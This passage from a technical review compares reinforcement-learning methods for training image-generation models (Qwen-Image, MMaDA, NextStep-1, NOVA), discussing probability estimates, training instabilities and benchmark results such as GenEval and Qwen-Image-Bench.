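- With no guidance at all, the rewards rose steadily, but the model gradually lost artistic styles and could no longer draw well-known people.
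- When they trained on all 40 denoising steps, reward hacking set in quickly and the images got worse within a few iterations.

In the second failure, Xu and colleagues' rewards kept rising while the model forgot things those rewards didn't measure. DiffusionNFT doesn't use guidance either, and Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks for it might have missed similar forgetting.

The final setup uses guidance only to generate the images. It also trains on a subset of the steps, mainly the noisy early ones that determine the overall structure. This makes the model less likely to raise its score by adding fine textures that the reward model scores highly but people don't find appealing.

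Training a model for generation could make it worse at editing, and vice versa, so Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, then trained a third to imitate both. As the third model generates an image, it learns at each step to match the velocity that the specialist for that task would have predicted. In their example pictures, this worked better than training one model on all the rewards together, although the jointly trained model also improved on the original.

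The final model did better on all five parts of Qwen-Image-Bench. The benchmark's judge is a model trained on more than 130,000 image–prompt pairs that 80 professional artists labelled.

| Qwen-Image-Bench (0–100) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.3 | 54.4 |
| Aesthetics | 57.1 | 58.7 |
| Alignment | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.5 | 51.8 |
| Creative generation | 58.2 | 64.9 |
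| Overall | 55.2 | 57.8 |

Human voters also favoured the trained model. In an arena where people compare images from anonymous models, its Elo rating for image generation rose by 78 points, from 1,115 to 1,193, which means people should prefer the new version to the old one about 61% of the time. Its editing rating rose by 93 points, so people should prefer the new version's edits about 63% of the time.

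This is stronger evidence of holistic improvement than any study on discrete tokens provides, because the voters judged whole pictures and the rewards explicitly covered composition and anatomy. However, the votes don't isolate composition or anatomy, and aesthetics improved least of the five benchmark scores. The gains also come from the whole process, including the final imitation stage. No one has applied the same rewards at this scale to a model with discrete tokens.

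Qwen-Image-Bench allows a rough comparison between Qwen-Image and GLM-Image, which combines discrete tokens with a diffusion decoder. GLM-Image scored 48.2 overall and the first Qwen-Image scored 49.2. GLM-Image was slightly ahead on quality (49.3 to 48.4) and slightly behind on aesthetics (50.6 to 52.3). Both models had gone through reinforcement learning, so discrete tokens didn't prevent GLM-Image from achieving a similar result on this benchmark.

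### Passing the reward's gradient into the model

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train a flow model on rewards. The first, used by Flow-GRPO, approximates a policy gradient using only the reward model's score. The second differentiates through the sampling process, so that the reward's gradient reaches the network's weights. For a 512 by 512 image, the reward model then provides a gradient of 786,432 values, one for each color channel of each pixel, instead of a single score.

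Zheng and colleagues call this approach highly effective but note that it requires a differentiable reward and that it can train only the last, least noisy steps, because backpropagating through earlier steps takes too much memory and can make the gradients explode.

Gradients can explode or vanish over many denoising steps because each step multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends on how strongly the step's output reacts to its input. A factor of 1.3 at each of 40 steps makes the gradient about 36,000 times as large, while a factor of 0.8 shrinks it to about a ten-thousandth of its size. The late steps, which the gradient reaches first, mostly refine details, so direct gradients are poorly suited to improving composition, which depends most on the early steps.

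With discrete tokens, the gradient can't pass through the step where the model picks a token. A developer can get an approximate gradient by replacing the chosen codebook vector with an average of the codebook vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives 60% to the vector (1, 0) and 40% to (0, 1), the decoder receives (0.6, 0.4), which changes smoothly with the probabilities. But this vector isn't in the codebook, so the gradient is computed for an image that the model would never generate. The straight-through estimator instead decodes the chosen vector and uses the average only to compute the gradient, so its gradient is also approximate. In Janus-Pro, the error could build up over 576 tokens, because each choice affects the later ones.

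A diffusion decoder such as X-Omni's is continuous, so a reward's gradient could train it directly. But the gradient would stop at the tokens and would not update the language model that chose them.

### A BAGEL-style model that shares its attention

Qwen-Image protects understanding by freezing the network responsible for it. BAGEL uses different weights for understanding and for flow-matching generation, but connects the two more closely because both work on one sequence and share attention layers. *LVRPO* (Mo and Yun, 2026) applied GRPO to a model of this kind, with eight outputs per prompt. The rewards measured how well words in the prompt matched parts of the image, whether the output met rules such as the number of objects, and whether it was factually consistent.

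GenEval rose from BAGEL's 0.82 to 0.91, with the largest gains in position (0.64 to 0.83) and in putting colours on the right objects (0.63 to 0.81). MMMU, which tests understanding, rose from 55.3 to 58.1. But Mo and Yun also used millions of additional training examples, and both the reward and the test included object counts. Larger groups did better, with GenEval at 0.84 for groups of two and 0.92 for groups of 16, which is the clearest sign that GRPO itself helped.

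Leaving out the reward for factual consistency lowered the MMMU score by 4.2%. Training such a model to make better images can therefore harm its understanding.

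## MMaDA and NextStep-1: discrete tokens by diffusion, continuous tokens in sequence

Janus-Pro generates discrete tokens one after another, and Qwen-Image generates a continuous latent all at once. The two models differ in both representation and manner of generation, so comparing them can't show which of these affects preference training. MMaDA and NextStep-1 swap the pairings, with MMaDA generating discrete tokens by a kind of diffusion and NextStep-1 generating continuous patches in sequence. Rao and Rachuri explicitly left open whether masked models such as MMaDA share the problem they saw in Janus-Pro.

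### Many paths to the same image

MMaDA normally fills in an image's 1,024 masked tokens in 50 steps, keeping the predictions with the highest confidence at each step. It predicts each token without conditioning on the others filled in during the same step.

The probability of an image therefore depends on the path. In the earlier picture of two tokens, each red or blue, suppose the network gives both colours 50% while both tokens are masked, and a 90% chance of a match once one is visible. It then produces red-red with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, if it fills in one token at a time, but 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, if it fills in both at once. The exact probability of a real image is a sum over all the paths that lead to it, and with 1,024 tokens there are far too many to add up.

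So discrete tokens don't guarantee an exact image probability. MMaDA computes an exact probability for each of the 8,192 codebook entries at a masked position, but it has no fixed order in which to multiply these probabilities.

### UniGRPO's estimate

Yang and colleagues, who built MMaDA, adapted GRPO to this situation and called the result UniGRPO. (*UniGRPO* (2026) describes a different method with the same name.) For images it works like this:

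1. MMaDA generates a group of images for a prompt. The reward is a tenth of the CLIP score plus a tenth of the ImageReward score.
2. UniGRPO masks a random share of the tokens in each finished image.
3. The network predicts the masked tokens from the prompt and the tokens that are still visible. The average log-probability of the correct tokens serves as the estimate for the image.
4. The ratio ρ compares the new network's probabilities for these tokens with the old network's, and the usual GRPO objective follows, with one advantage for the whole image.

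Training updates the network several times on the same images, each time with a different share masked. The first share is random and the others follow at even intervals, for example 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. On school mathematics problems, this schedule gave steadier rewards than choosing every share at random. An earlier method for masked language models averaged over as many as 128 random masks, which is too slow to repeat throughout reinforcement learning.

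In the two-token picture, the estimate differs between matching and mismatched colours when only one token is masked. The network then gives the correct token a probability of 90% in a matching picture and 10% in a mismatched one. With both masked, it gives 50% in either case.

UniGRPO also trained MMaDA's answers, with rewards for correct results and for the right format. These are the scores before and after:

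| Measure | Before UniGRPO | After UniGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65.2 | 73.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| GeoQA (geometry with diagrams) | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| CLEVR (questions about simple scenes) | 27.5 | 34.5 |
| CLIPScore of generated images | 29.4 | 32.5 |
| ImageReward of generated images | 0.84 | 1.15 |

Every score rose, but CLIPScore and ImageReward were also the training rewards for images. On GenEval, a more independent test, *Sketch Then Paint* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.56 for MMaDA without UniGRPO and 0.63 with it. Scores for counting and two-object scenes improved most, while the position score rose only from 0.14 to 0.20.

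### Which tokens the network should see

Luo and colleagues object to random masks because the visible tokens may include some that MMaDA generated later than the masked ones. If a table's legs are visible, for instance, the position of its top is almost certain, but the model may have chosen that position when the whole picture was still masked. The estimate is then a poor measure of how uncertain the model was when it made the choice.

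The proposed alternative, HT-GRPO, records the order in which the model filled in the tokens. It treats the first 30% as structure and the rest as refinement. It uses each group of nine images for eight updates: two on all tokens, four on structural tokens and two on refinement tokens. It multiplies the advantage by 1.5 for structural tokens and by 0.5 for the others. To compute ρ, HT-GRPO masks the entire image, so the network predicts every token from the prompt alone.

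Luo and colleagues compared this method with two others on MMaDA and Lumina-DiMOO, another masked model with discrete tokens. MaskGRPO, from *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), re-masks finished images and uses separate estimators for text and images. TraceGRPO shows the network exactly the tokens that were visible when it made each choice.

| Training | MMaDA, GenEval | MMaDA, DPG-Bench | Lumina-DiMOO, GenEval | Lumina-DiMOO, DPG-Bench |
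|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 70.5 | 0.83 | 81.9 |
| MaskGRPO | 0.80 | 75.8 | 0.88 | 82.2 |
| TraceGRPO | 0.79 | 74.4 | 0.87 | 82.6 |
| HT-GRPO | 0.83 | 81.1 | 0.92 | 84.5 |

The jump from UniGRPO's 0.63 to 0.80 or more may come as much from the rewards as from the estimates. The 0.63 is the published score of the original MMaDA, whereas HT-GRPO used HPSv3, a CLIP score and UnifiedReward. The table also gives little support to the objection about later tokens, since TraceGRPO avoids that problem entirely and did no better than MaskGRPO on GenEval. HT-GRPO's advantage seems to come from several parts together. Either giving all tokens equal credit or letting the network see the structural tokens lowered its GenEval score on MMaDA from 0.83 to 0.81.

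HT-GRPO is an extreme test of the idea that a loss made of separate terms can't teach qualities of the whole image. Because every image token is masked, no term depends on the other image tokens, whereas in Janus-Pro the terms do. In the two-token picture, the network would give each token a probability of 50% whether or not the colours match, so this method couldn't directly learn to prefer a match. Yet MMaDA's position score rose from 0.14 to 0.73 after HT-GRPO training.

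The prompt probably explains much of this. If it specifies a dog to the left of a bench, the network can learn to put dog tokens on the left using only the prompt. Parts of the image that have to match in ways the prompt doesn't specify should be harder to learn. But all predictions share the same weights, so an update on a fully masked image can also change what the network predicts for a partly masked one.

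MMaDA's images also scored higher on appearance, including on some measures that weren't used as rewards. ImageReward rose from 0.64 to 0.86. Scores from UniPercept, an automatic rater, rose from 47.5 to 49.5 for structure and from 58.8 to 59.3 for aesthetics. The UniPercept gains are small, and no people rated the images.

### How NextStep-1 draws a patch

NextStep-1 generates patches in a fixed order, so the chain rule applies as it does for Janus-Pro. The language model takes the prompt and all patches generated so far as input, and its output guides a small flow-matching network that turns noise into the 64 numbers of the next patch.

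In ordinary training, the squared error of the small flow-matching network trains both that network and the language model. *NextStep-1* reports that the small network's size hardly matters. Newly trained versions with 40 million, 157 million and 528 million parameters scored 0.55, 0.55 and 0.56 on GenEval. The paper concludes that the language model does the core generative modeling and the small network mainly draws samples.

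NextStep-1 has the opposite problem to MMaDA. The probability density of an image is exactly the product of one factor per patch, but the flow-matching network samples each patch without outputting that patch's factor.

### DPO with 20,000 prompts

StepFun built its preference pairs from about 20,000 prompts. The model generated 16 images for each prompt, and ImageReward ranked them. StepFun then picked the chosen image at random from the top four and the rejected image at random from the other twelve. For a second set of pairs, before generating the images, the model wrote a detailed plan in words and added it to the prompt. Training took 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.000002.

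*NextStep-1* describes the loss only as DPO inspired by Diffusion-DPO. The obvious way to apply that method would be to compare denoising errors patch by patch, with the image's own earlier patches as context. The developers published neither a formula nor scores from before and after this stage, so the stage's effect is unknown. The finished model scored 0.63 on GenEval, or 0.73 when it wrote a plan first, and 85.3 on DPG-Bench.

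The pairs may also have been weaker than necessary, because a chosen image can rank fourth and its rejected partner fifth. SILMM's experiments on DreamLLM had shown that a continuous model learns much less when the rejected images come from the middle of the ranking.

### Small errors that grow

*NextStep-1* names several instabilities:

- With strong guidance, the mean and variance of the generated numbers drift as the image progresses, and visible flaws appear. At a guidance strength of 1.5 both stay stable, but at 3.0 they diverge in the later patches. Rescaling each channel in the tokenizer largely fixed this.
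- After the developers moved from 4 to 16 numbers per position, some images showed blocks of noise late in generation, noise across the whole picture or a faint grid. They suspect numerical errors, too little training and a position code that treats the image as a single line, in that order.
- Fine-tuning on small datasets either changed almost nothing or abruptly overfitted. The model needed about a million examples to improve substantially, whereas diffusion models can often adapt with a few thousand.

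NextStep-1 also reports that the tokenizer with the most added noise gave the highest training loss for the generator but the best images. Tokenizers that gave a low loss led to images resembling pure noise, so the generator's loss is a poor guide to image quality here.

Xu, He and Ke (2026), in *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation*, tested where such errors come from by training sequential models on raw pixels and comparing them with diffusion models of the same size. Every image had 256 patches. With 48 numbers per patch, the sequential model's FID was slightly worse than the diffusion model's (4.06 against 3.55). With 768 numbers per patch, the gap was much larger (7.68 against 4.56).

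The sequential models in this comparison were trained with noise added to the earlier patches. Without it, FID rose from 4.06 to 6.71 for small patches and from 7.68 to 9.94 for large ones. A model trained only on perfect earlier patches does worse when it has to continue from its own slightly wrong ones. The mechanism should be similar in NextStep-1, although the experiment used ImageNet categories and no preference training, and NextStep-1's 64 numbers are compressed features instead of pixels. Janus-Pro's codebook prevents part of this problem because the model never passes on a vector that is slightly off.

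### Reinforcement learning on continuous patches

In the successor model, NextStep-1.1, StepFun replaced the DPO stage with 1,000 steps of GRPO, using PickScore and a text-recognition score as rewards. StepFun's *NextStep-1.1* (2026) reports that with ordinary Flow-GRPO, the gradients spiked, training occasionally collapsed, the images showed signs of reward hacking, and PickScore fell steadily although it was part of the reward.

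StepFun blames updates that used images from a slightly outdated version of the model, along with small numerical mismatches that sequential generation amplifies. With NextStep-GRPO, a strictly on-policy version, the reward kept rising. Mismatched probabilities had also caused LongCat-Next's training on answers to collapse, and that model uses only discrete tokens, so the problem isn't limited to continuous ones.

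The finished model makes cleaner images, but it also had far more pretraining, with 500,000 steps at low resolution instead of 200,000. StepFun's only table of scores for the new method comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the method did slightly better than Flow-GRPO. For NextStep-1.1, StepFun provides only reward curves and sample images.

*MAR-GRPO* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) provides better measurements on two smaller models, NOVA and Harmon. Both fill in masked positions over 64 steps, somewhat like MMaDA, but a small diffusion network samples continuous numbers for each position. MAR-GRPO computes probabilities from the denoising steps, as Flow-GRPO does.

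Training all of NOVA with GRPO soon became unstable, and the model's HPS score began to fall after about 250 updates. Ma and colleagues suggest two causes. As the small network changes, it turns the same output from the large network into a different picture, so what the large network has to learn keeps changing. The random noise in denoising also makes the gradients noisy. They froze the small network. For the 30% of positions where denoising runs differed most, they estimated the probabilities from several runs instead of one. They also left out positions where a step didn't bring the image closer to its final state.

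| NOVA | HPS (the reward) | Aesthetic score | Shape (T2I-CompBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.76 | 5.79 | 0.549 |
| GRPO on both networks, best checkpoint | 27.57 | 5.78 | 0.539 |
| Small network frozen, best checkpoint | 28.65 | 5.83 | 0.550 |
| With several denoising runs | 29.06 | 5.90 | 0.575 |
| With selected positions | 29.35 | 6.01 | 0.578 |

ImageReward, which wasn't used in training, fell from 0.44 to 0.38 with plain GRPO and rose to 0.64 with the full method. On Harmon, the full method was only slightly better than plain GRPO, and Ma and colleagues don't know why. Training only the small network failed. The reward rose briefly and then dropped.

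X-Omni also succeeded with the part that draws the details, its decoder, frozen during GRPO. But X-Omni's language model could compute exact token probabilities, whereas NOVA's large network gets its training signal only through the noisy small network.

### Two separate obstacles

| | Probability of one piece | Probability of the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | Exact | Exact product in a fixed order |
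| MMaDA | Exact, given the visible tokens | Sum over too many paths |
| NextStep-1 | Not available directly | Product in a fixed order, but of unknown factors |

The representation determines the first column. Without a codebook, a network needs a sampler to draw each piece of the image, and the sampler's randomness enters the training signal. The second column depends on the order of generation, and a codebook doesn't help if that order can vary.

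Inexact probability estimates seem to be less of a problem than generating continuous numbers in sequence. Three very different ways of estimating the probability, using random masks, recorded paths or the prompt alone, all brought MMaDA's GenEval score to about 0.8. Most of the serious instability appeared when a model generated continuous numbers over many rounds, each building on earlier output. Qwen-Image also uses continuous numbers, but it refines the whole latent together, so it never builds on finished patches that are slightly wrong.

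This narrows Rao and Rachuri's advice to try continuous representations. If Janus-Pro's codebook were replaced with continuous patches but the model still generated images sequentially, it would lose its exact probabilities and add a noisy sampler. NextStep-1.1 and NOVA both needed special measures before GRPO worked reliably, whereas plain GRPO improved Janus-Pro.
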